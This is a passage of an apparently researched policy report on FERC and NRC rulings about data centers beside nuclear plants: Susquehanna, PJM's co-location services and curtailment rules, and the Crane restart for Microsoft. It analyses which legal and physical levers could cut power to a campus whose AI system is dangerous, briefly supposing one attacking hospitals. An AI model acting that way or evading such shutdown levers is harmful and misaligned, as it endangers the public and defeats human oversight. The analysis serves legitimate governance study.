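Phillips wrote that data centers should pay their fair share for using the grid. But he voted against the remedy that Exelon's utilities proposed, which would have required every load synchronized with the grid to take one of PJM's two standard services. He explained his vote in a February 2025 statement published by FERC.

### The rehearing and the appeal

A company that wants to challenge a FERC order in court must first ask FERC to reconsider it. Talen asked on November 20, 2024, but PJM did not. On December 23 FERC said it would address the request in a later order, and Talen took this as clearing the way for an appeal, according to the American Public Power Association. Talen's subsidiary, Susquehanna Nuclear, petitioned the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit on January 15, 2025.

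FERC denied the rehearing request on April 10, 2025. Christie and See were again in the majority and Phillips again dissented, as RTO Insider's *FERC Sustains Order Rejecting Expanded Susquehanna Co-located Load Arrangement* (2025) reported. The majority repeated that PJM had not shown its terms to be necessary. It also said that other companies could still file nonstandard agreements for co-located data centers, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Again Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility* (2025). Susquehanna Nuclear filed a second petition in May, and the court combined it with the first.

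In its brief that August, Talen asked the court to throw out both orders, arguing that they rested on "a series of fundamental legal errors" (E&E News, *Talen urges court to reverse FERC order on nuclear power*). One of its main arguments concerned the wording of FERC's test, which refers to "specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues, or other unique factors". Talen read these as alternatives, so that a reliability concern at Susquehanna would be enough even if other plants shared it. FERC's *Brief of Respondent Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2025) replied that the word "other" means that everything on the list has to be unique. Two 2016 orders gave Talen some support, because in them FERC had called terms unique even though it had accepted the same terms before. The brief answered that a 2021 decision had since clarified the test, and courts generally defer to FERC on such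 matters.

Talen also pointed out to the court that in March 2025, before the rehearing order, PJM had withdrawn the guidance the majority had relied on heavily. FERC's lawyers argued that the court had to judge the decision on the evidence available in November 2024. They added that Talen could have asked FERC to reopen the record. Instead, Talen had written to FERC in April to urge a quick ruling and had not mentioned the withdrawal.

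FERC's lawyers first argued that the court should not hear the case at all. They said the campus's move to the front of the meter, then due in spring 2026, would make the dispute moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. A victory for Talen would in any case only have sent the agreement back to FERC for another decision. The argument about timing has weakened, since Talen later said that the move would continue until spring 2027. The rest of the argument is stronger, because Talen had already found another way to supply a larger campus.

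The outcome of the appeal is unclear. FERC's page on the appeal, last updated in October 2025, lists no decision, and *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal note in Talen Energy's annual report for 2025, does not list the case among the company's lawsuits.

### Blocking growth, changing terms and disconnecting a customer

In November 2024, FERC blocked an increase in the power Talen could supply to the campus, but Talen could continue supplying it under the existing 300 MW agreement. FERC could block the increase only because the parties needed its approval to raise the limit.

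FERC can reject an agreement only after someone files it. Its lawyers told the court, quoting an earlier ruling, that FERC plays an "essentially passive and reactive role" when it reviews a filing under section 205. If Exelon and AEP had not protested, FERC staff might have approved the larger agreement by letter, as they did the original 300 MW agreement. After losing, Talen turned to a front-of-the-meter arrangement that it said needed no FERC approval.

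To change the terms for a campus that is already running, FERC would have to use section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it act on its own initiative. It must find the existing terms unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory before it can impose new ones. PPL had told FERC during the Susquehanna case that it now considered the 300 MW agreement unjust and unreasonable, but the majority was ruling only on PJM's new filing. In February 2025 FERC opened a section 206 case on co-location across PJM, and ten months later it found PJM's rules inadequate, according to K&L Gates' *FERC Orders PJM to Reform Tariff for Co-Located Generation and Load*.

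FERC could perhaps use section 206 to lower or end Susquehanna's 300 MW allowance. Judging by the PJM case, this would take months, far too slow for an emergency. FERC would also need a reason that fits the statute, such as unfair rates or a threat to reliability. When Talen argued that the larger agreement would serve national security, FERC said the subject was beyond the scope of its inquiry. An official who wanted to shrink the campus because of a dangerous AI system might get the same answer. But FERC did include national security among the topics of its wider PJM case, so it has not ruled the subject out everywhere.

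The November order may have made the existing campus slightly harder to control. PPL had warned that a rejection would put it and PJM in an "untenable position" on reliability. The market monitor opposed the new agreement but agreed that it dealt with reliability problems that the old one did not address. The rejection left PJM without a contractual ban on automatic switching to the second reactor and without the reporting duties that Phillips had listed.

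The safeguards in the rejected agreement were not a large loss, because the isolation breaker and the plant's duties under the 2023 agreement remained. None of the rejected safeguards would have let PPL or PJM cut off a campus that was operating normally. FERC had no easy way to keep the safeguards while refusing the extra 180 MW. PJM could have filed them separately, but it did not pursue the agreement after the rejection.

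FERC used its power over the plant's interconnection to decide what PJM, PPL and Talen could agree to. Its lawyers told the Fifth Circuit that the agency had asserted a "relatively modest power" and was not directly regulating the plant. Nobody in the case asked FERC to order a running customer disconnected, which would require someone to open a breaker. To cut the 300 MW that the campus was already entitled to receive, an official would have needed Talen's cooperation or an order under another law.

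## FERC's co-location rules and the curtailment plan it refused

While Talen was still contesting the Susquehanna ruling, FERC started work on general rules for data centers behind a power plant's meter. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2025) opened the case on February 20, 2025. This show cause order required PJM and the utilities that own its lines to either justify PJM's tariff (the rates and terms for using the regional grid) or say how they would fix it. The resulting rules determine when PJM may stop delivering power to a campus and what equipment must enforce the limit.

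### PJM's objection to relying on relays

PJM replied in March 2025 that its tariff was adequate, although some parts could be clearer, and described eight ways to connect a large load. It opposed three of them, two of which relied, as Susquehanna did, on protective equipment to keep the load from drawing grid power if the plant stopped. PJM objected that if the equipment failed, the grid would suddenly have to supply a very large load. It told FERC that a few such sites might seem tolerable, but the risk would grow with their number.

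In response, Constellation's witness Herling, who had once directed transmission planning at PJM, argued that a fully redundant scheme lets grid power through only if the main and backup relays both fail just after the generator stops. He could not recall PJM ever planning for such a coincidence. PJM had already told FERC that it had seen protection schemes fail. Susquehanna's equipment failed to block grid power in November 2023, but Talen later added to that equipment, so the outage is weak evidence against a fully redundant design.

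### What FERC found wrong in December 2025

On December 18, 2025, FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding* found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable. The tariff had no clear rules for how a plant could serve a co-located campus, and utilities in the region had filled the gap in different ways. The tariff also did not identify a customer whom PJM could hold responsible when such a campus drew power from the grid.

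FERC also objected to making every campus take network service, because PJM might then build lines for a campus that was willing to do without them. The existing tariff also let a campus avoid paying for regulation service, which corrects moment-to-moment mismatches between supply and demand, and black start service, which restarts the grid after a blackout. FERC found that a campus whose plant is synchronized with the grid uses both services, even if it draws no energy from the grid. It therefore sided with the market monitor on the question that had divided the parties at Susquehanna and required campuses to pay for both services based on their full demand.

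The last fault was in an older rule that let utilities subtract on-site generation from their customers' demand when calculating transmission charges. PJM said the rule suited small sites, such as a warehouse with solar panels. A data center that took all its power from a neighboring nuclear plant could have reduced its charges to zero, and PJM would still have had to serve it when the plant stopped.

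Under the December order, a plant that serves a co-located campus must name an "eligible customer", who signs an agreement for transmission service on the campus's behalf. The customer can be the data center's owner or, where state law allows, a company set up for the purpose. An existing plant may not start supplying a campus until the necessary grid upgrades, protection schemes and meters are in service, and the plant's owner pays for any upgrades. Plants that already serve a campus must also name a customer, so the requirement would apply to whatever remains of Susquehanna's 300 MW arrangement when the rules take effect.

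At Susquehanna, PJM had expected to have no contract with whoever ran the campus's high-voltage equipment. The new agreement would give PJM a contract with someone on the campus's side, though that party could be an intermediary company with no staff at the breakers. A plant owner who refuses to name a customer can disconnect from the grid and supply the campus as an island. PJM maintains that a nuclear unit cannot run that way, which would rule out this option for a reactor's owner.

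### The three new services

An eligible customer can still choose network service. FERC told PJM to create three alternatives for campuses able and willing to limit what they draw from the grid. All three require a separate meter for the campus so that PJM can distinguish the campus's demand from the plant's output.

With firm contract demand service, a campus reserves a fixed number of megawatts for at least a year and has no right to draw more. PJM plans its lines and buys generating capacity for only that amount, and it can interrupt that supply only when it would also interrupt other firm customers. PJM normally buys capacity three years ahead, so FERC barred customers from switching between firm and non-firm service as prices change.

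Non-firm contract demand service is for occasional use. The campus reserves grid power for an hour to a month, if the lines have room, and PJM can interrupt that power before it interrupts firm customers. PJM buys no generating capacity and builds no lines for this service. A campus may combine it with firm service, for instance by reserving extra power for the weeks when its reactor is refueling. A campus that never intends to draw from the grid must still sign up for non-firm service, at zero megawatts, and pay for regulation and black start.

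Interim non-firm service is for a campus that has asked for full network service but is waiting for PJM to finish the upgrades. Several commenters told FERC that data centers might have to wait seven to ten years for grid power. While it waits, a campus can take whatever power PJM can deliver reliably. It pays the network rate but nothing for generating capacity, and it accepts that PJM may interrupt its service. Once the upgrades are finished, it becomes an ordinary network customer, and PJM can no longer interrupt it early.

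In all three services, PJM interrupts power from the grid, not power from the plant. FERC acknowledged that a campus on interim service may be able to keep taking energy from the plant beside it after PJM curtails its grid supply. This is good for the grid because the campus stops using its lines, but it leaves the computers running.

### Switches, meters and penalties

FERC left most of the technical terms to written arguments and settled many of them on June 18, 2026, in its *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing*. PJM had proposed to hold firm customers to their limit through fines and the threat of disqualification, without requiring them to install equipment that enforces it. FERC rejected this because PJM rarely orders firm customers to cut their use, and PJM itself doubted that fines alone would stop a campus from taking more power than it had reserved.

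A customer on any of the three services will therefore need control or protection systems that keep its withdrawals within the reserved amount. The customer may use a special protection scheme like Susquehanna's or propose another system. A special protection scheme must be fully redundant, so that if one set of equipment fails or is out for maintenance, a separate set can do the whole job. The customer pays for the studies, and PJM and the transmission owner can review the design, which requires their agreement.

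PJM also wanted live data on each campus's demand. It had not yet worked out exactly what it needed, so FERC told it to submit detailed rules on data, metering and relay settings.

No single party operates the switch. When a reactor trips, the protection system acts automatically. When the grid is short of power, the customer must shed load on PJM's instruction, under procedures in its service agreement. The utilities told FERC that the transmission owner and the customer may each own the breakers at their own facilities. They also wanted protection on both sides of the point of interconnection, which Constellation called unnecessary in most cases.

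FERC approved the order in which PJM curtails customers. PJM may interrupt non-firm and interim customers when the network cannot carry enough power, or before it calls on the Pre-Emergency Load Response Program, whose members have agreed in advance to reduce their use. Firm contract demand has the same protection as network service. Clean energy trade groups asked for published triggers and for estimates of how often interruptions would happen. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, asked how PJM would send and enforce its instructions. FERC left these details to PJM's manuals and individual agreements so that operators could respond to conditions as they arose.

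All load in PJM's region now takes network service, and PJM's computer systems cannot distinguish one kind of transmission service from another. PJM proposed that a campus with both firm and non-firm service receive them through separate feeders, the cables that leave a substation. Constellation objected that this would be discriminatory and cause delay. FERC found that PJM had not justified the requirement, because better software could treat everything up to the firm limit as firm and the rest as non-firm. A shared feeder is cheaper for the campus, but it requires the campus's own controls to cut the non-firm load. With separate feeders, an operator could have cut that load by opening a breaker.

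A customer that twice fails to follow an instruction to cut its electricity use loses its transmission agreement, according to *FERC Greenlights PJM Co-Located Load Framework in Part* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026). If the customer's protection equipment misoperates, PJM suspends service for up to 120 days the first time and terminates the agreement the second time. These severe penalties give a campus a strong reason to maintain its equipment, but they apply only after something has gone wrong.

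The June order also changed the December rules in other ways. FERC required PJM to offer non-firm service every day that the lines have room, after PJM had tried to restrict it to times when the plant was out. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026), FERC also opened the new services to customers with behind-the-meter generation, whom the December order would have kept on network service. These customers can still subtract their own generation from their demand, up to 50 MW, and existing users of the old rule have three years from December 2025 to adjust.

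Commissioner Judy Chang agreed with the order but worried that campuses taking little or no grid service would leave other customers to pay for the lines. FERC had considered an extra charge for relying on the grid but put off the decision until it had seen how the new services worked. That could take some time, because PJM proposed to start the services on June 1, 2029. FERC asked PJM to justify the date and say whether the interim and non-firm services could begin sooner.

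### A 1,000 MW campus beside a reactor

Suppose a campus that uses 1,000 MW around the clock sits behind the meter of a 1,260 MW reactor, the size of one Susquehanna unit. The campus has reserved 200 MW of firm contract demand. While the reactor runs, it supplies the whole campus and sends the other 260 MW, less what the plant itself uses, to the grid. The campus pays for transmission and generating capacity on the 200 MW it reserved, and for regulation and black start on the full 1,000 MW it uses.

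If the reactor then trips, its output falls to zero, but the computers and their cooling still need 1,000 MW. The protection system has to disconnect 800 MW of that load while keeping the circuits for the other 200 MW and the plant's own offsite power supply connected. A single breaker like the one Talen described at Susquehanna would not be enough, because it would cut off the whole campus. The disconnected load has to shut down or run on batteries and generators.

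| Situation | From the reactor | From the grid | Off, or on backup | Change for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor running | 1,000 MW | 0 | 0 | none |
| Reactor trips, controls work | 0 | 200 MW | 800 MW | 460 MW worse off |
| Reactor trips, controls fail | 0 | 1,000 MW | 0 | 1,260 MW worse off |
| Reactor trips, campus has also reserved 300 MW non-firm | 0 | 500 MW | 500 MW | 760 MW worse off |
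| PJM then curtails the non-firm 300 MW | 0 | 200 MW | 800 MW | 460 MW worse off |

The last column adds the 260 MW that the grid no longer receives to whatever the campus starts to draw. If the controls fail, the grid is as badly off as if the reactor had served only the public, and PJM may have bought no capacity to cover 800 MW of the campus's demand. The controls also have to work quickly. A group of industrial customers and Amtrak told FERC that many traditional large loads cannot shut off immediately when their on-site generation trips. A data center can disconnect more easily than a steel mill because its batteries can power the servers while a breaker opens.

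As the first row shows, PJM could curtail all of the campus's grid service while the reactor is running without turning off any of the computers. If the reactor trips, the campus can still draw 200 MW from the grid, a fifth of its load, and its owner decides which servers to keep running. Because that 200 MW is firm, PJM would interrupt it only when it interrupts other firm customers. A campus that had reserved no grid service would have only its own backup after a trip. Buying firm service therefore makes a campus harder to cut off.

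### Orders to six grid operators

On the same day in June, FERC issued show cause orders to PJM and to the grid operators for California, New England, New York, the Midwest and the southern plains. The orders concern large loads in general, including those in front of the meter. In its order to PJM, FERC (2026) noted complaints that large loads were not joining the transmission system efficiently.

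In October 2025 the Department of Energy sent FERC a proposal to speed up connections for large loads and asserted that FERC had jurisdiction over them, according to White & Case. FERC responded by issuing orders to the regional operators and left the proposal open for the rest of the country. Each operator had 30 days to report on whether it had enough generation for existing and new large loads, and 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. The National Law Review suggests that the PJM rulings may show how FERC will treat the other five operators.

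### The plan FERC rejected in October 2026

Supply was a larger problem for PJM than co-location. Wilson and colleagues cite estimates that PJM expects to add 2 to 3 gigawatts of new supply a year against 5 to 7 gigawatts of new data center load. The price it pays generators to be available rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $269.92 for the following year. In a complaint, the market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM could turn large loads away. FERC denied it and pointed to other pending cases and expected filings, RTO Insider reported. One of them was a "connect-and-manage" plan, under which PJM would connect large loads but require them to curtail their use when the system was under strain.

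According to Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026), the plan would have let new data centers join the grid without bringing new power supply if they agreed that PJM could cut them off first in a shortage. Data centers that brought matching new generation would have been exempt. The plan was the closest PJM came to a general power to switch off AI campuses, and it would have covered data centers that take all their electricity from the public grid.

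On October 9, 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC found the curtailment plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory. FERC turned down both central proposals, the interim service for loads without new generation and the "bring your own new capacity" rules. Marcellus Drilling News counts two small pieces that FERC kept and gives state authority as the main reason for rejecting the rest. The surviving changes affect how PJM tracks and manages very large new users, according to *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) says that whether to cut off data centers in a shortage is now largely up to the states.

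FERC had approved early curtailment for co-located campuses only four months earlier. It probably treated the two cases differently because of the boundary between interstate transmission and retail sales, which it reaffirmed in its December 2025 order. A campus that chooses non-firm transmission accepts interruption as a term of a federal service and pays less in return. A rule that selects which retail customers lose power in a general shortage, based on whether anyone has built generation for them, looks much more like a term of retail service.

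The distinction is thin, since in both cases PJM tells a data center to use less electricity to keep the grid running. FERC had also shown some unease about open-ended interruption. In December 2025 it refused to let the interim service for co-located campuses last until PJM solved its generation shortage, and instead tied the service to the completion of specific upgrades. In June it allowed PJM to curtail those customers during a generation shortage, but only while they waited for the upgrades.

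As for discrimination, PJM's plan would have treated two otherwise identical data centers differently if only one brought a new power plant. PJM had similarly suggested in 2025 that loads bringing generation could connect faster, and Constellation had objected that this would put existing plants at a disadvantage. PJM can fairly reply that a load arriving without new supply makes a shortage worse, but so does a data center that connected the year before, and the plan would have put the burden of curtailment on the newcomers.

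About ten days earlier, FERC had also frozen an emergency auction through which PJM hoped to obtain power for data centers. By mid-October PJM had lost, at least temporarily, its main plan for adding supply and its main plan for cutting demand.

### The November filings

The grid operators filed their proposed reforms in November. PJM's proposal would replace separate studies of large loads and generators with a single year-long review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. In October 2025, PJM had told FERC that it had no process of its own for connecting loads, because utilities generally handled them under retail tariffs. Two energy companies, ENGIE and Enchanted Rock, had complained that separate studies could leave a data center and its power plant with different start dates.

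Other operators focused on flexible loads, rules for customers who bring their own generating capacity, and making costs more transparent. Any rule that favors customers with their own capacity will have to avoid the discrimination that FERC saw in PJM's version.

A joint review would give PJM more influence over a campus before it connects, because PJM could find out early what protection equipment the site needs and delay the project until that equipment is ready. PJM would gain no new way to disconnect a campus that is already running.

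### Using the rules against a dangerous AI system

Officials might try to stretch one clause from the case. FERC records that PJM reserved the right to curtail all three new services, on a non-discriminatory basis, where continuing them "would endanger persons or property". FERC's ruling on curtailment approved the order of priority without discussing this clause. Read literally, the clause might cover a campus whose AI system was attacking hospitals, but in a transmission tariff it more naturally refers to an electrical hazard, such as a damaged line. The right would also belong to PJM, which has no expertise in judging AI systems and would risk a lawsuit from the customer if it judged wrongly.

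The ordinary grounds for curtailment are even less useful to an official who wants to stop a single campus. PJM can interrupt non-firm service when power or transmission is short, but it must treat similar customers alike, so singling out one campus at any other time would break its own rules. As a penalty, PJM can end a campus's agreement only if the campus ignores instructions or its equipment misoperates. The campus might then lose the plant's power as well as its grid supply, because a plant may serve co-located load only if somebody takes transmission service for that load. But the owner would presumably contest that, and the dispute could outlast any emergency.

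National security came up in the case, as it had at Susquehanna. Commenters argued that AI's importance to defense called for quick decisions and faster connections. The market monitor and a Virginia electric cooperative answered that other customers matter to national security too, and the cooperative warned that co-location could raise those customers' prices. No one cited national security as a reason to turn anything off.

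The equipment may be more useful than the rules. PJM will have a named customer, a separate meter and controls that can hold a campus to a limit, including zero. Some of those controls will have to follow a changing limit, because non-firm reservations can change by the hour. An official with separate authority, such as a DOE emergency order that covered the situation, could tell the customer to set its grid limit to zero and check the meter for compliance. This would have been harder at Susquehanna in 2024. But while the reactor is running, the official would also need someone to disconnect the cable to the campus, and none of the three services gives PJM control over that cable.

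FERC might be able to change this. Its December order cites court rulings that allow it to require physical changes to generating plants if those changes are closely enough related to interstate transmission. A breaker between the plant and the campus that PJM could open remotely would arguably qualify, because it would protect against the failure of a site's own controls. Even then, PJM could use the breaker only for the purposes in its tariff, unless another law allowed more.

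The October decision leaves the most authority to the states, but how much they have behind the meter varies. PJM told FERC that, as it understood Pennsylvania law, a company that agrees to sell electricity to a data center might not be regulated as a public utility, and that New Jersey had declined to regulate some sales to large users. PJM saw a possible gap between state and federal authority, but FERC disagreed. It reasoned that a campus connected to the grid may receive services from the distribution and transmission systems, and that whoever regulates each system has jurisdiction over those services. This establishes who sets the charges, but not which state official, if any, could order the campus to stop drawing power while the reactor is supplying it.

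A state legislature could create that power. Texas already lets its grid operator disconnect some large customers, but only in a grid crisis. Without such a law, an official might have to rely on what the campus's owner had agreed to. The utilities warned FERC that a customer's promise to interrupt its own use would at best bind the company that signed it. If that company sold the campus, the buyer could refuse to honor the promise.

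## Crane: a reactor contracted to Microsoft but connected to the grid

Microsoft's contract for the Crane reactor avoids the disputes over relays and meters that FERC dealt with, because Microsoft's data centers will draw their power from the public grid rather than by cable from the plant. For now the NRC has more authority over Crane than over any running reactor, but that authority does not cover the computers.

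### The plant and the contract

The Crane Clean Energy Center stands on an island in the Susquehanna River, about 10 miles from Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Until 2025 it was officially named Three Mile Island Unit 1. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, but the accident did not damage Unit 1, which ran until September 20, 2019. Its owner, now called Constellation, closed it for economic reasons. The reactor was still producing more than 99% of the electricity it could produce in its last year, according to *Returning the Crane Clean Energy Center to an Operating License Basis*, a presentation by Moore, the manager who leads licensing for the restart.

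In September 2024, Constellation and Microsoft agreed to reopen the reactor through a 20-year power purchase agreement (Acharya 2026, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*). The plant will produce 835 MW, or about 7.3 terawatt-hours a year if it never stops. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Clean Energy Site Clears Environmental Hurdle* describes the contract as supplying carbon-free energy from the plant to the PJM grid.

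The restart will cost $1.6 billion, according to *Concern persists as former Three Mile Island nuclear plant progresses* (The Express, 2026). DOE closed a $1 billion loan to Constellation in 2025 to cover part of the cost, so the federal government is the project's lender as well as its regulator. At a public meeting in July 2026, NRC officials said the plant was on track to produce electricity by mid-2027. Acharya had reported a month earlier that Constellation was aiming for late 2027.

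Microsoft's 20-year contract will probably outlast the plant's current license, which expires on April 19, 2034. If the 20 years begin in 2027, they will end in 2047. Constellation plans to apply early in 2029 for a renewal that would take the plant to 2054. Under NRC rules, a plant that applies at least five years before its license expires can keep running until the agency decides. An application in early 2029 would narrowly meet that deadline, so the expiry date alone is unlikely to stop the reactor.

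### What Microsoft would lose if Crane stopped

Crane has generated no electricity since 2019, and Microsoft's data centers are running without it. If the reactor tripped after restarting, PJM's system would lose 835 MW, and PJM would call on other plants to replace it. Microsoft's data centers would still receive power from the grid. Crane has no protection scheme like Susquehanna's because it has no data center campus to disconnect.

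If Crane shut down, Microsoft would lose the carbon-free supply that it counts against its electricity use, and perhaps a favorable price, depending on the contract. Its servers would keep running, and an official who wanted to cut power to them would have to identify each data center and go to the utility that serves it. The plant's owner could offer little help.

A long shutdown could still affect AI companies indirectly. Crane's output is roughly a third of the new supply PJM expects to add in a typical year, so losing it would worsen the region's shortage and might delay the connection of new data centers. But even if PJM had to order blackouts, Microsoft's data centers might not lose power.

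### The approvals a closed reactor needs

A reactor's owner closes it for good by certifying to the NRC that the reactor has permanently stopped operating and that the fuel is out of the vessel. Once the NRC has put both certifications on file, the license no longer allows the owner to run the reactor or put fuel in it. This happened at Crane in September 2019. The license remained in effect, because a license continues until the NRC notifies the owner that it has ended.

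The regulations contain no procedure for reversing these certifications. In 2021 the NRC declined to write one, but it noted that no statute or regulation prohibited a restart. Constellation has therefore assembled its approvals from ordinary licensing tools. In November 2024 it asked for a one-time exemption that would let it withdraw the certifications. It then asked for three license amendments, which the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) describes:

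- The amendment requested in July 2025 would restore the operating license and the technical specifications, the detailed limits within which operators must keep the reactor.
- The security amendment, requested in October 2025, would replace a plan that covers only the stored spent fuel with one for a working plant.
- The emergency amendment, also requested that October, would restore the emergency plan and the organization that carries it out.

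Together these would restore what the NRC calls the operating licensing basis, the requirements a running plant must meet. Constellation must also give up exemptions it received for decommissioning, such as permission to spend the decommissioning fund on managing spent fuel. When the NRC accepted the amendment requests for review in February 2026, it stressed that acceptance did not indicate whether it would approve them.

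The NRC finished the environmental review in September 2026 with a finding of no significant impact, after publishing a draft in June and taking comments for 30 days, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Because of that finding, the NRC does not have to prepare a full environmental impact statement. DOE took part in the review because its financing decision also needed one. For its 2025 statement on the loan, DOE (2025) had relied on and republished a study that the NRC completed in 2009.

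Constellation has also obtained permission to receive new fuel, but it still may not load the fuel into the reactor. In 2022 the NRC had removed the last of the plant's authority to store nuclear fuel under the license. The NRC's *Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center Issuance of Amendment No. 307* (2026), dated July 1, lets the company receive fresh fuel and keep it in a vault, in pools or in shipping containers. Constellation must first restore the equipment and procedures for handling it. Among other requirements, when fuel is in a pool, staff must check every seven days that the water contains enough boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps prevent a chain reaction.

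The NRC's *Updated Restart Inspection Activity Plan for Christopher M. Crane Clean Energy Center* (2026) schedules inspections through June 2027. Inspectors planned to examine cybersecurity in August 2026 and fire protection in the weeks beginning November 30 and December 14. In January they will examine how the plant handles losing one of the three conductors that bring in its power, a fault that could disable safety equipment without the plant's controls detecting it. A second round of operator licensing exams is due in April.

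The timing of the NRC's decision may depend on the emergency exercise in February 2027. Constellation, the state, five counties and local responders will respond to a simulated radiological emergency while federal officials evaluate them. Moore says the emergency plan needs a successful evaluation for final approval, so the main approvals are unlikely to come before then. Constellation must also send the NRC a letter on the plant's readiness and any remaining work.

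According to the NRC's *Regulatory Perspectives on the Potential Restart of Facilities in Decommissioning*, if the plant meets every requirement, the agency issues all the licensing approvals on the same day and agrees with the owner on a date for them to take effect. Constellation can then withdraw its 2019 certifications, load the fuel and start the reactor.

The physical work has to keep pace with the paperwork. When Moore prepared his presentation, workers had drained and de-energized most of the major systems, and the spent fuel pool was empty. A restart is feasible partly because they had not removed any major component. The plant needed new main transformers to send power to the grid.

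### Borrowed capacity rights

Crane also needs transmission capacity. PJM agreed that the plant could reconnect in 2027 but found that the upgrades needed to deliver all of its power safely might not be finished until after 2030. Constellation tried to avoid this delay by using the capacity interconnection rights of two 380 MW units at Eddystone, another of its Pennsylvania plants. Both units had been due to close in 2025, but DOE kept them open through emergency orders.

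Constellation argued that the Eddystone units could obey those orders without their capacity rights, because a plant doesn't need such rights to generate electricity. On June 1, 2026, FERC granted a waiver that lets Constellation transfer the units' 760 MW of rights to Crane. FERC found that the waiver could allow Crane to operate fully before the end of 2030 and would not harm others, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026).

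The transferred rights equal about 91% of Crane's output. FERC qualified their benefit with the word "potentially", so the waiver does not guarantee full output on the first day. If FERC had refused the waiver, Crane could still have restarted, but it would have had to wait for the upgrades before delivering all its power. Microsoft's data centers would have kept operating as before.

### Why permission is easier to withhold than to take away

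The NRC does not currently have to act to keep Crane shut down, because the plant's license prohibits operation until the agency changes it. If inspectors find a serious gap in fire protection this month, the NRC does not need to prove that the public is in danger or defend a shutdown order. It can wait until Constellation fixes the problem, and Constellation bears the cost of the delay.

Constellation applied for the amendment allowing it to store fuel on June 27, 2025, and the NRC granted it just over a year later. During the review, NRC staff audited the company's documents and sent it questions. No member of the public had commented on the agency's preliminary view that the change posed no significant hazard. If permission to store fuel took a year, the NRC can delay a restart for a long time without refusing it.

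Once the approvals take effect, delay will favor Constellation, because its license will let the reactor keep running if the NRC does nothing. To stop the reactor against Constellation's wishes, the agency will have to issue an order, give reasons and be ready to defend them. It can act quickly in an emergency, but even then it must decide to issue the order.

| Period | What Constellation may do at Crane | If the NRC does nothing |
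|---|---|---|
| September 2019 to June 2026 | Maintain the closed plant | The reactor stays off |
| Since July 1, 2026 | Also receive and store new fuel | The reactor stays off |
| After the main approvals take effect | Load fuel and run the reactor | The reactor can run until at least April 2034 |

Palisades, a reactor in Michigan, has already made this change. It moved to the NRC's program for operating reactors on August 25, 2025, about a year before its owner, Holtec, began to load fuel. The NRC therefore gave up its strongest power, to keep fuel out of the reactor by withholding approval, long before the reactor could generate electricity. During fuel loading in August 2026, one fuel assembly tilted from upright. Holtec paused the work, according to Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). If Holtec had wanted to continue,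 the NRC would have had to intervene to stop it.

Oversight continues in a different form after the change. The NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026), dated August 31, recorded two violations of very low safety significance, for which the agency did not formally cite the company. That is a reasonable way to treat small faults, and it shows that the agency would normally want much more than a rule violation before stopping a plant.

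Regulators' power to stop Crane is limited even now. The plant never lost its license, so NRC staff do not review it as they would a new reactor but concentrate on what has changed since just before the shutdown. Eric Epstein, who lives within 12 miles of the plant, asked for a hearing in April 2026, arguing that evacuation plans neglected day care centers, nursery schools and adults who cannot walk. In June, a licensing board of three NRC judges agreed that he lived close enough to bring a challenge but refused him a hearing. The board wrote that the NRC had judged the adequacy of emergency planning when it first licensed the plant, and "that ship has long since sailed". He could still petition the NRC separately to modify the license.

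The board's reading may be legally correct, but it weakens the claim that a restart is as hard to win as a new license. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press that most US plants date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, while climate change is making extreme weather worse. He thinks owners could restore these plants if regulators set the right level of safety and owners spent enough to meet it, but he says this is not happening. If he is right, the NRC is not demanding enough before it lets Crane reopen, even though it has the power to keep the plant closed.

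The NRC has to judge the requests against the Atomic Energy Act and its own rules, so it could not keep the reactor closed for any reason it liked. Constellation could challenge a refusal, or a delay that had no basis in either. DOE also has a reason to want the restart, because it has lent money that the plant is supposed to earn back, and the NRC set up a panel of senior staff to identify obstacles early and resolve them promptly. The NRC's power to keep the reactor closed is firm as long as Constellation has safety work to finish, but it would be much weaker if the plant were ready and the only remaining objection concerned what Microsoft does with its computers.

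### How most nuclear supply reaches data centers

Crane is one of three closed US plants whose owners are trying to restart them. The other two are Palisades, which closed in 2022, and Duane Arnold in Iowa, which closed in August 2020 after a windstorm damaged it two months before its planned retirement. The three plants would return 2.25 gigawatts to the grid, and DOE is lending as much as $4.4 billion for the work. As of October 2026, no commercial reactor anywhere was known to have generated electricity again after starting decommissioning. Crane has a contract with Microsoft and Duane Arnold has one with Google, but Palisades has no contract with a technology company.

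Technology companies are also paying for more output from operating reactors. On September 30, 2026, Constellation announced a 20-year agreement with Amazon to support a 190 MW expansion of Calvert Cliffs, a 1,790 MW plant in Maryland (Mirza, 2026, *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant*; Walton, 2026, *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*). A larger 20-year agreement with Google followed within a week. It supports 890 MW of uprates (equipment upgrades that raise a reactor's output) at 11 reactors in PJM's region (Patel, 2026, *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*). The Google deal is worth $4.3 billion, according to Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates*.

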